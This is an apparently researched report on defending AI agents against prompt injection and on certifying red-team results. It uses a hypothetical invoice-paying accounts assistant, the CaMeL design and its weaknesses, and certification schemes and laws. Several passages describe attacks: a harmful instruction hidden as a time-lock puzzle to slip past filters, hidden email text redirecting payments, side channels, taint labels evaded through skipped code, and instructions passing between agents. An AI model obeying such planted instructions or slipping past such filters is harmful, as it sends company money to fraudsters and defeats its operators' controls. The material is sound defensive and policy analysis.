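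One attack on prompt filters uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long, fixed computation to solve. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside the puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no fast filter can tell this prompt from a harmless one.

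This is an impossibility result, but it shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues designed theirs to solve hidden puzzles and admit that its behaviour is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when someone used a flaw that had looked theoretical to steal over $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. A company could also pay for a slower filter. That might be too expensive for a chat service with millions of users, but an accounts department with 200 invoices a day could probably afford it.

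A much simpler argument applies to the accounts assistant. A false invoice can match a genuine one word for word, because the only difference is whether anyone delivered the paper. Any filter that checks only the email, however good, must treat the two alike, so it either lets fraudsters through or turns honest suppliers away. To tell them apart, the company needs information from outside the email, such as the warehouse's record of what arrived.

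### Why the NCSC and AI developers expect prompt injection to persist

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. The argument is based on how language models work, not on a theorem.

A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so developers can use parameterised queries to prevent it from running a visitor's text as a command, whatever the visitor types. SQL injection attacks, which rely on such text being run, peaked around 2010 and are now rare. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands inside an email, or mark the email as data, but both methods add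 a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

This is why David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as NIST's taxonomy does. The comparison is accurate about the cause, but it may lead developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf.

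He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who fools the model can use all of its tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. They should also log failed attempts to use a tool, since an attacker will probably need several tries. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

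AI developers have made similar statements about their own products. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses automated red-teaming to find attacks before criminals do. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company hopes to keep making attacks harder by finding new ones earlier and closing gaps faster.

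Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.5 that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. The Decoder suggested that a later model, Opus 5, might have solved the problem in browsers, but some attacks still worked in a more general test.

These companies have some interest in lowering expectations, because a customer who has read such a warning can't easily complain about a breach. But they also lose sales by admitting that their agents are vulnerable, so the admissions deserve some weight. The admissions are predictions about current language models, not proofs, and a future model that really kept instructions apart from data could make them obsolete.

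### How CaMeL limits a deceived model

Even if models can still be fooled, a developer can limit what a fooled model does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. An agent restricted in this way can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

David C recommends a related rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside supplier can't order payments from the company's account, so a model that has read the supplier's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied literally, this rule would stop the accounts assistant from paying any invoice.

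CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", gets around this by dividing the work. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that it builds on Willison's earlier "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay today's invoices for goods that have arrived. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

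1. The planning model reads the clerk's request, but none of the emails, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and uses the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values of a specified kind, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
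5. Before each use of a tool, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and either allows or denies the action.

The planning model's program might look like this:

```
for email in todays_emails():
    invoice = quarantined_model(email, "order number, amount")
    order = find_order(invoice.order_number)
    if order.delivered and not order.paid and invoice.amount == order.amount:
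        pay(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
```

Suppose an email contains hidden text instructing the assistant to send €1,900 to a new account. Even if the text misleads the quarantined model, that model can only return an order number and an amount. The program has no step that pays a new account, and the email can't add one.

Separating the models isn't enough by itself, because the planning model could have written a program that pays whatever account number appears on the invoice. A fraudster would then only have to print his own number there, without giving the assistant any instruction. CaMeL's labels let the company prevent this with a policy that money may go only to accounts from its supplier register. The fraudster's number has the label "email", so the policy blocks the payment. Similarly, if a label restricts a supplier's bank details to the company's staff, a policy can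 prevent the mail tool from sending them to an outsider.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that text from an outsider can't add steps to the program or supply a value where a policy forbids it. The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack, so it also covers wordings nobody has thought of yet. But it requires an honest request from the user, correct policies, and an interpreter that tracks every value.

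### What CaMeL costs and where its guarantee ends

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an agent without restrictions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. The paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

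Better planning won't help with every task. If a clerk tells the assistant to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, the planning model can't write the program without the email's contents. This limit has little effect on an assistant that matches invoices with orders, because the steps are the same every day, but it might make one that handles complaints much less useful.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists delays and a growing number of policies among the problems that arise when a large company uses the design. The accounts department would need rules for payments, mail and searches of the store. When a rule blocks a legitimate payment, somebody will ask for an exception, and a fraudster may later exploit it.

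*Operationalizing CaMeL* also points to side channels, through which information leaks without anyone sending it. For example, a supplier who wants to know the amount recorded for an order could send invoices for different amounts and see which one the assistant pays. The payment would comply with the policy, but the supplier would still learn the amount.

CaMeL's labels can also fail to reflect an attacker's influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) shows that this may happen when a program skips part of its code. Suppose a program sets "safe to pay" to yes, then changes it to no if the quarantined model reports that an email looks suspicious. If an attacker gets the quarantined model to report nothing suspicious, the line that changes the value never runs, and "yes" keeps its trusted label although the attacker determined it.

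Garby and colleagues conclude that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, offers a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. The design still has value when a program is short enough to check. An engineer can check that the five-line program for paying invoices contains no such path, but an agent that writes a new 300-line program for every request is much harder to trust.

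Companies that use several agents have another problem, because malicious instructions can pass from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attack of this kind that starts with instructions planted in a database. If the accounts department had one agent to read mail and another to make payments, the payment agent might treat a message from the mail agent as a trusted request. CaMeL's separation would extend to the payment agent only if the labels travelled with the message.

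A policy that examines one action at a time may also miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. In principle, such a rule could require a clerk's approval before any payment above the limit.

### Which attacks on the accounts assistant remain

Suppose the company rebuilds its assistant around CaMeL, with the program above and the two policies on bank accounts and supplier data. If the labels and policies work, the main attacks would turn out as follows.

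| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden text orders a payment to a new account | Fails, because the program has no such step and the policy rejects the account |
| An email asks for another supplier's bank details | Fails, because the label allows only staff to read them |
| An email quotes another supplier's order number and amount | Partly succeeds, because the company may pay a genuine supplier early |
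| A registered supplier invoices for paper it never delivered | Fails, unless someone at the warehouse records a false delivery |
| An email misleads a clerk who reads the assistant's summary of it | Can succeed, because the clerk is reading text that the attacker influenced |
| A clerk with a grudge requests a false payment | Can succeed within the limits of the tools, because CaMeL trusts the user |
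| A fraudster telephones a clerk and has a supplier's account number changed | Can succeed, because the new number is now in the register and has a trusted label |

CaMeL also does not stop the clerk who wants a pancake recipe. He is the user, so his request goes straight to the planning model, and only that model's own safeguards can block it.

The telephone fraud is probably the most serious of the remaining attacks. The fraudster never contacts the assistant, which follows its rules correctly when it pays him. The company would have to protect the register itself, for example by requiring two clerks to confirm a change and by waiting a week before the first payment to a new account.

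A limit on the total loss protects against attacks that the company hasn't anticipated. If the payment software refuses to send more than €5,000 a day, and a clerk who doesn't rely on the assistant checks the payments each evening, a completely deceived assistant can lose €5,000 before someone can stop it. This limit doesn't need CaMeL, and it holds whether the attacker used a jailbreak, a poisoned model or a false delivery record. It works only if the assistant has no other way to make payments and can't change the limit.

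To test this limit, a red-team tester can take the model's place and send commands directly to the tools, as an attacker with full control of the model would. She might split a payment into a hundred parts, order two payments at the same instant to corrupt the running total, or set the date forward to start a new day. If she gets more than €5,000 out, the company has found an ordinary software error and can repair it. If she doesn't, the result is more informative than 1,000 failed malicious emails, because it doesn't depend on how hard the model is to fool. She could still have missed an error in the payment software, but engineers can review that software in full.

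The limit covers only the harm that the company named. An attacker who can't take €6,000 might still copy the supplier list or delay every payment for a week, and the company would need a separate limit for each. Some harms are difficult to cap. If one forbidden answer from a chatbot is enough to help someone build a weapon, a daily limit on answers offers little protection, and the developer has to rely on safeguards that experts may eventually break.

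## Who certifies a red-team result and how long it holds

Suppose a software vendor starts selling the accounts assistant to other companies. A buyer wants to know whether the assistant resists fraud, but the vendor won't share its red team's report because the report lists attacks that work. The vendor instead sends four certificates: its lead tester has passed an exam, an industry body has accredited her firm, the vendor has a certified system for managing AI, and the assistant has a certificate for AI agents. All four could be genuine even if the testers had got money out of the assistant within a week.

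### People, firms, management systems and products

Strictly, a certificate is an assessor's statement that a named version of a system met named requirements on a given date, but people in the market use the word more loosely. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a review of assessment methods, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons among the things an assessor can check. The vendor's four certificates cover four of these.

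| Certificate for | What the buyer learns | What the buyer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| A person | She passed an exam | Whether she tested this assistant, and how well |
| A testing firm | The firm met a body's rules on staff and methods | What it was hired to attack and what it found |
| A management system | The vendor has policies, named responsibilities and regular reviews | How the assistant behaves under attack |
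| A product | A named system met named requirements on a date | How it fares against other attacks, or after a change |

A personal certification belongs to one tester. The *Candidate Handbook* (2024) of AI CERTs, a commercial exam provider, bars holders from transferring a certification to another person or entity. A testing firm that advertises certified staff may therefore have none left after a resignation. Exams may also measure the wrong thing, since a tester can know the theory and still be poor at inventing attacks.

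CREST, a non-profit membership body for the security-testing industry, accredits firms and separately examines individual testers. Its accreditation is useful evidence that a firm handles clients' data properly and follows a method. But unless the accreditation explicitly covers AI, the firm may never have attacked a language model.

The main standard for management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An auditor checks whether the vendor identifies the risks of its AI systems, gives someone responsibility for each, and reviews the results. A vendor could do all this very well and still have an assistant that follows instructions in hidden text, with that flaw listed in its risk register.

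### Who checks the certifier

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers need some assurance about the certifier, which accreditation is meant to provide. An accreditation body checks whether a certifier has competent staff, follows proper procedures and keeps its commercial interests out of its decisions. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, and the United Kingdom has UKAS. CREST also uses the word "accreditation", but for its approval of testing firms rather than for a check on certifiers.

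*ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) is a new standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability, financing, and auditors' technical competence, including their knowledge of AI. A buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check whether the certifier's accreditation extends to AI management systems, because a firm accredited for ordinary quality management might issue AI certificates outside that accreditation.

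Each layer of checking is further from the product. The red team attacks the assistant, the certifier reads the red team's evidence, and the accreditation body examines how the certifier works. If the red team's test was poorly scoped, the certifier and the accreditation body could both do their jobs and still not notice.

Red-teaming is also harder to accredit than a routine laboratory test. An accreditor can check a laboratory by asking it to measure a sample whose value is already known. Red-teaming has no such sample, because two good teams may find different flaws in the same system. An accreditor could build one by planting 20 known flaws in a practice system and counting how many each team finds. This would show which teams are weak, but a team that finds all 20 may still miss the kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

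### The missing ETSI document

EN 304 223 would be the obvious basis for certifying an AI product's security in Europe, but ETSI does not appear to have published TS 104 216, the companion document on how to assess conformity with it, yet.

Two assessors can currently certify against the same standard after doing very different work. One might require six weeks of adaptive attacks while another accepts an afternoon of static testing, and both certificates would name EN 304 223. A buyer who receives a certificate should therefore ask for the assessor's test plan.

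### AIUC-1 and who earns money from it

Private schemes have moved faster. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). arc42's *AIUC-1* notes that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. A consultancy's listing on AWS Marketplace gives 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Assessors review a company's operational controls once a year and test the product at least quarterly.

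Of the four certificates in the vendor's folder, the AIUC-1 certificate is closest to certifying a red-team result, because the scheme includes attacks on the product. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the tests cover risks including prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. *What is AIUC-1*, a summary of the controls by the consultancy CompliancePoint, states that third parties must evaluate the system's robustness to harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months.

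AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, works with the vendor to close them, and runs the technical tests, after which an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman, a firm that sells these audits, says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The British standards company BSI also audits for the scheme, and describes its part in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC therefore carries out the attacks, though it also wrote the standard and advised the vendor on how to meet it. A tester who helped repair a filter has some reason not to find that the repair was bad. The outside auditor reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it, because reviewing evidence of a test doesn't involve attacking the product again.

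Tying AIUC's certification scheme to insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester a stake in the result, according to the notes for *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast episode featuring AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani. If an insurer has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss, lenient tests cost it money.

The argument has some force, but an insurer wants to know the risk, not necessarily to refuse it. Suppose an insurer charges €10,000 a year for €100,000 of cover against fraud through the accounts assistant. If it puts the chance of a full loss at 5% a year, it expects to pay out €5,000 and keep €5,000 before costs. Certifying the assistant can therefore be profitable, even though the insurer expects one such customer in 20 to be robbed each year. The insurer also loses nothing from harms the policy excludes, such as a leaked supplier list. Insurance could still improve testing in the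 long run, because insurers could use claims to see which tests had predicted losses.

The podcast notes also claim that nobody can dilute the scheme, since a system either passes thousands of adversarial scans or it doesn't. Whether that is true depends on what the scans contain. If they were thousands of rewordings of a few tricks, a vendor could report an impressive number, but a buyer would learn very little from it.

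Audit firms also profit by selling audits, consultancies by selling preparation for them, and certified vendors by using the result in their marketing. This is normal for certification and doesn't make AIUC-1 worthless. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has followed earlier schemes, writes that a new certification takes several cycles to settle, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. Zeltser places AIUC-1 at the start of that process.

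### What laws and pledges require

Governments have begun to ask for outside checks, but few rules require both a compliance audit and a red-team test of the system.

| Rule or pledge | Adversarial testing | Outside check | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Not required by the article | Law |
| EU Code of Practice | Part of the required model evaluations | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Binds those who sign |
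| Illinois SB 315 | No set test | Yearly audit of compliance and internal controls | Law; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No direct duty | Private bodies could certify AI systems | Bill from 2025 |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | None | A state register of AI auditors | Bill from 2025 |
| White House accord | No enforceable duty | An external auditor | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the terms | Outsiders working inside the company | Pledge |

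Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for very large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Because the duty concerns the model, it would bind the company that trained the model inside the accounts assistant, if that model is powerful enough, but not the vendor that connected it to a payment tool.

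The Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one whose risks are already well understood, or if they searched for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception may matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce. A developer that relies on it must still allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

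Illinois's frontier AI safety law, enacted in July 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires independent audits of those with annual revenues above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier-model law requires such audits. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the start of a move from disclosure to third-party verification.

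The auditor mostly has to verify paperwork. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains material deviations and assesses its internal controls. If a developer has promised a red-team exercise before every release, the auditor can check that one took place. A developer that promises less will have an easier audit. A developer could pass even if its red team broke every safeguard, provided that it recorded the result and responded as the framework said it would.

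A buyer of the accounts assistant would also learn very little from the law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Penalties are modest for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a developer with only $500 million in annual revenue, those fines would be 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, so an embarrassing finding in a published report might hurt the developer more.

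Auditors with the right skills are scarce, but the 2028 start gives the field time to train more, roughly a year and a half according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The two Californian bills dealt more with the people and organisations that assess AI systems than with the assessments themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and given certified developers some protection in court. That protection would give developers a reason to choose the most lenient organisation, unless the state supervised those organisations closely. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

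The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No court can enforce it, so its value to a buyer depends on what the auditors publish.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see safeguards being weakened to meet a deadline, which a tester who arrives for two weeks before release would probably miss. But the embedded evaluator would also depend on the goodwill of people she sees every day. Whether the pledge leads to red-teaming, an audit or neither depends on what the evaluators may access and what they may say in public.

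### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

The developer usually pays for its own assessment. The Illinois bill addresses the crudest conflicts of interest. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The audit report must also describe how the auditor managed any conflicts.

Under those rules, an auditor still wants to be hired again. An auditor who earns €200,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for ten years puts €1.8 million of future fees at risk with a harsh first report. Someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or a group of buyers, could choose the auditor, or the law could require a change of auditor every few years. But after each change, the new auditor spends the first months learning how the company works.

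Scope is a more serious problem, because an honest assessor can reach a misleading result if the scope is badly chosen. Under ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the organisation under assessment defines the scope, translates the requirements into measurements and provides the evidence. An outside assessor verifies or formally accepts the scope "where applicable". Under DORA, by contrast, the financial authority must approve the scope of a bank's test.

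Under TS 104 008, a risk that the organisation accepts instead of mitigating is no longer part of the assessment. A vendor could therefore accept the risk of prompt injection, give its reasons, and truthfully report that its assistant conforms. An external assessor who has to agree to the scope might object, but a self-assessment has no outside party to do so. The certificate should therefore list any accepted risks.

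Auditors' access matters as much as the audit's scope. Illinois's auditors get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits could be tolerable for an auditor reviewing policies, but less so for one who has to compare thousands of log entries.

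Red-teamers instead need a high query limit and accounts that the developer won't close for attempting jailbreaks. They also need a version of the system without the outer filters, for the same reasons the accounts assistant's testers switched off the mail filter. A tester who has only the public product can imitate only an attacker who uses one account and gives up quickly.

Whether anyone outside learns the result depends on who has the right to publish it. In Illinois, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions but must describe their nature and justify them as far as it safely can. Under the engrossed wording, even the attorney general has a right only to the redacted report.

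The EU's Code of Practice is better for researchers on this point. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings. Signatories may ask for a delay in publication while they fix a flaw, normally of no more than 30 business days. This promise would help the researcher who sent the accounts assistant a false invoice for one euro, if the Code covered products like that assistant.

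### Why developers limit access

The Illinois bill allows developers to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and each can be a good reason to restrict access. A tester with a copy of the weights is one more person a thief could steal them from. A version of a model that doesn't refuse requests is dangerous in itself if it can explain how to make a nerve agent. A report that includes a working universal jailbreak would help anyone who read it before it was fixed. The logs of a deployed assistant contain customers' messages, which the developer may have no right to share.

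Developers may redact a red-team report to avoid bad publicity as well as to withhold instructions that someone could misuse. They can give the same justification in both cases, so an outsider can't tell which kind of information was removed.

Developers can address most legitimate concerns about disclosure without keeping everything secret. Testers can work on the developer's premises so that the model weights stay there. A government body with security clearance can test the most dangerous abilities. A developer can withhold the wording of an attack but publish how long it took to find, what access the testers had and whether the developer has fixed the flaw. Protecting trade secrets is rarely a plausible reason to withhold how many weeks the testers had.

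### Why certificates age

If an assistant passed a red-team test on 1 March, its certificate remains true of the version tested. But the buyer has less reason over time to infer that the version running in November would also pass, and for an AI product that inference can weaken quickly.

Product certifiers have dealt with change before. UL, an American product-safety company, issues certificates valid for three years, with annual visits, and may suspend them when the product changes, according to a secondhand account by AI CERTs. That works if the manufacturer knows when its product has changed. The accounts assistant might go through the following year without anyone at the vendor thinking of it as a new product:

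- In April the model's developer replaces the model behind the same interface. The new one is better on average but may be worse at resisting false invoices.
- In June someone adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to be more helpful to suppliers who complain about late payment. Fraudsters complain about late payment.
- In August a customer asks for a tool that edits bank details, and the vendor switches it on for everyone.
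- In October nothing changes, but somebody publishes a new method of attack.

The October case is the hardest for a certifier because nothing in the vendor's records would reveal it. For example, AISI announced an automated jailbreaking technique in February 2026. A January certificate that relied on the hours a human expert needed to jailbreak the system would have lost much of its value within weeks, even though the system had not changed.

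AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a sensible response, but if a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it will be in place for about six weeks on average before the next test. A gang that takes €1,900 a day can take roughly €80,000 in that time.

### Continuous assessment under TS 104 008

ETSI published TS 104 008 in January 2026 to replace what it calls a "snapshot" of compliance with continuous assessment. The EU AI Act doesn't require this method, but ETSI expects future harmonised standards will probably require something like it.

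The method starts with a list of the requirements that apply to one system, from laws, standards, contracts or the organisation's own policies. Someone then breaks each requirement down until a program can check it. One of ETSI's examples, similar to the accounts assistant, is a support-desk assistant that reads customers' tickets, summarises them and drafts replies. It might leak names or telephone numbers into its summaries or logs. The organisation turns the general duty to protect personal data into specific measurements.

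For false invoices, the steps might look like this:

1. Requirement: an email must not cause a payment to an account outside the supplier register.
2. Risk: hidden instructions redirect money.
3. Metric: the number of such payments in 1,000 test emails.
4. Threshold: zero, with a written justification.
5. Frequency: every night, and whenever a new model goes into use.
6. Result: a program compares the count with the threshold and updates the assistant's conformity status.

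The assessment status is compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If the measurements miss their thresholds, the organisation or its assessor has to revoke or adjust the status. A new assessment can follow a planned trigger, such as a date or a software update, or an event, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. ETSI also wants people affected by the assessment to approve the method at the start, and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

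A vendor can record its own status, give its evidence to an outside assessor, or use that evidence to apply for a certificate. ETSI imagines a "living certificate", where the certifier's software continuously reads the vendor's evidence and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The vendor would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier for judging it correctly.

Products made from several companies' components can use nested assessments. The vendor's program would query the model developer's program to check whether the model still conforms, and include the result in its own report. This would help with the unannounced model replacement in April. It wouldn't establish that the combination is safe, because a model and a payment tool that each conform can still be dangerous together.

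A threshold of zero causes a practical problem, because the assistant can fail on some nights by chance. Suppose it wrongly pays on one email in 10,000, and the program sends it 1,000 varied emails a night. About 9.5% of nights will produce at least one bad payment, so the assistant will lose its status around 35 times a year without having changed. The vendor would be tempted to loosen the threshold or to rerun the test until the assistant passed. ETSI requires organisations to identify sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system and in any AI used by the testing tool. In this case, it would be better to treat one bad payment as a flaw to repair than as noise, because a gang can also send 10,000 emails.

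A nightly program's greater weakness is that it mostly repeats known attacks. ETSI's method requires organisations to assess cybersecurity but doesn't require anyone to design new attacks against the system, so the method can't replace people or adaptive programs.

It also requires a company to have monitoring infrastructure, staff who can turn legal requirements into metrics, and an AI literacy programme before starting. A large vendor can spread that cost over many customers, but a mid-sized company with one assistant probably can't.

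### When to test again

A workable schedule would combine the nightly program with human testing at the moments when the program is most likely to miss something.

| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New model, or a silent update by its developer | All saved attacks, then several days of new ones |
| New tool or wider permission | An attack on that tool, with the tester issuing commands in the model's place |
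| Edit to the system prompt or filter | All saved attacks; people test any edit that affects payments |
| New published method of attack | An attempt with that method within days |
| Successful fraud or a credible report of a flaw | Suspension of the relevant claim, repair, then a search for variants |
| Twelve months without any of these | A new exercise with a revised attacker model |

Under this schedule, large changes cost the vendor much more than small ones, so the vendor has a reason to call every change small. The certificate should therefore list which changes count as large. "Any new permission to move money or edit bank details" leaves less room for dispute than "any significant change."

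Bug bounties keep outsiders looking for attacks between red-team exercises. They are good at producing attacks that the vendor's own testers didn't think of, and the vendor pays mainly for results. But six months without a claim is ambiguous evidence. The assistant may be strong, or nobody may have bothered because the reward was €200 and a false invoice brings in €1,900. A vendor that cites its bounty should also publish the reward, the number of active participants and some estimate of their effort, as Anthropic did for its classifiers.

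ETSI EN 304 223 requires a disclosure policy, which covers people who find a flaw without looking for a reward. But a report that reaches only the vendor doesn't help a buyer relying on the certificate. Suppose a researcher reports in March that a certain phrase gets any invoice paid, and the vendor fixes the flaw in May. The certifier should hear about it in March and mark the certificate as under review. Otherwise, a buyer could sign a contract in April based on a test that the researcher and vendor already knew was out of date.

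### Fields for an informative certificate

TS 104 008 lists four things for an organisation to include when it communicates its conformity: the identity of the system, the provider's name and address, a statement that the system conforms, and the standards used. A vendor could provide all four in two lines without telling the buyer whether anyone had red-teamed the system.

A certificate for the accounts assistant could contain the following without revealing a working attack. The figures are invented.

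| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Accounts Assistant 4.2, with the exact model version, a hash of the system prompt and filter rules, and a list of tools and permissions |
| Assessors | Names of the testers and the certifier, and the scope of the certifier's accreditation |
| Interests | The vendor paid both; neither advised it on repairs or sells it insurance |
| Requirements | EN 304 223, December 2025 edition; recommendations also checked; risks the vendor accepted |
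| Attacker | A fraud gang with €20,000, several months, email and telephone, and the AI tools available in October 2026 |
| Scope | Model, filters, mail store, payment tool and clerks; the bank and the model developer's servers excluded because the vendor could not give permission |
| Access | Email and telephone for two weeks, then the system prompt and filter rules |
| Effort | Three testers for six weeks; 14,000 emails using about 60 distinct methods, some automated |
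| Rule for success | Money reaches an account the testers control, confirmed by bank record |
| Results | No success with all safeguards on; 9 of 20 false invoices paid with the mail filter off; the €5,000 daily limit held |
| Open findings | Two, one serious: a clerk changed a bank account after a telephone call; repair due 15 December |
| Withheld | Wording of the successful emails, until the vendor has repaired the weakness |
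| Validity | Tested 2 November to 11 December 2026; ends after 12 months, or at once if the model or a payment permission changes |
| Current status | An address where the certifier shows whether the certificate is valid, under review or withdrawn, with a contact for reporting flaws |

Vendors would probably resist the row on open findings most, because a competitor with a vaguer certificate would look better. A buyer can counter this by asking every bidder for the same fields and counting any left blank against the bidder.

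## Competing criteria for adequate red-teaming

A buyer might receive a complete certificate for the accounts assistant, listing three testers, six weeks, 14,000 emails, and no false invoice paid with all safeguards on. She still has to decide whether that was enough testing. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds "no agreed way" to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, and buyers of accounts software have none either. Most judgements of whether testing was adequate rely on one of five criteria: effort, coverage, the strength of the attacker, a pass mark or a structured argument.

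### Five criteria and who uses them

Effort is the easiest criterion to check, because a buyer can count hours, people or money. IAPS (2024), an AI policy think tank, asked NIST to set minimum resources for auditors after consulting evaluators about their needs. Europe's rule that the simulated attack on a bank must last at least 12 weeks is also an effort criterion. But how much testers can find in a given time depends on their access and information. A tester who knows a filter's rules may find as much in an hour as one without them would in a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get little access, information or time, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means.

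People who prefer coverage ask whether testers tried every known kind of attack. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* treats this as the main goal of AI red-teaming and describes how testers use lists of attacks and harms to organise their work. For the accounts assistant, the list might include jailbreaks, hidden instructions, a poisoned mail store and theft of bank details.

Testers can't cover every input, even if they cover every kind of input on a list. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, use an argument from software testing to explain why. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so 40 decisions can produce more than a trillion routes. Predicting how the untested routes behave requires an assumption about how errors are distributed, and nobody can check that assumption.

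Others judge red-teaming mainly by how capable the attackers were. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for specifications for red teams that can imitate the most capable attackers, RAND's fifth category, because states may want AI companies' weights and research. It warns that companies often give red teams too few resources or restrict what they may attack, which can create a false sense of security. The experiments with adaptive attacks support this criterion, since defences that stopped weak attackers fell to stronger ones. But the criterion is less useful for a mid-sized company testing its accounts assistant, because a test against attackers as capable as a foreign intelligence service would show only that the company can't keep them out.

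A pass mark sets a limit on the outcome, such as no more than one successful attack in 1,000 malicious emails. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their safety policies, unlike most other AI developers.

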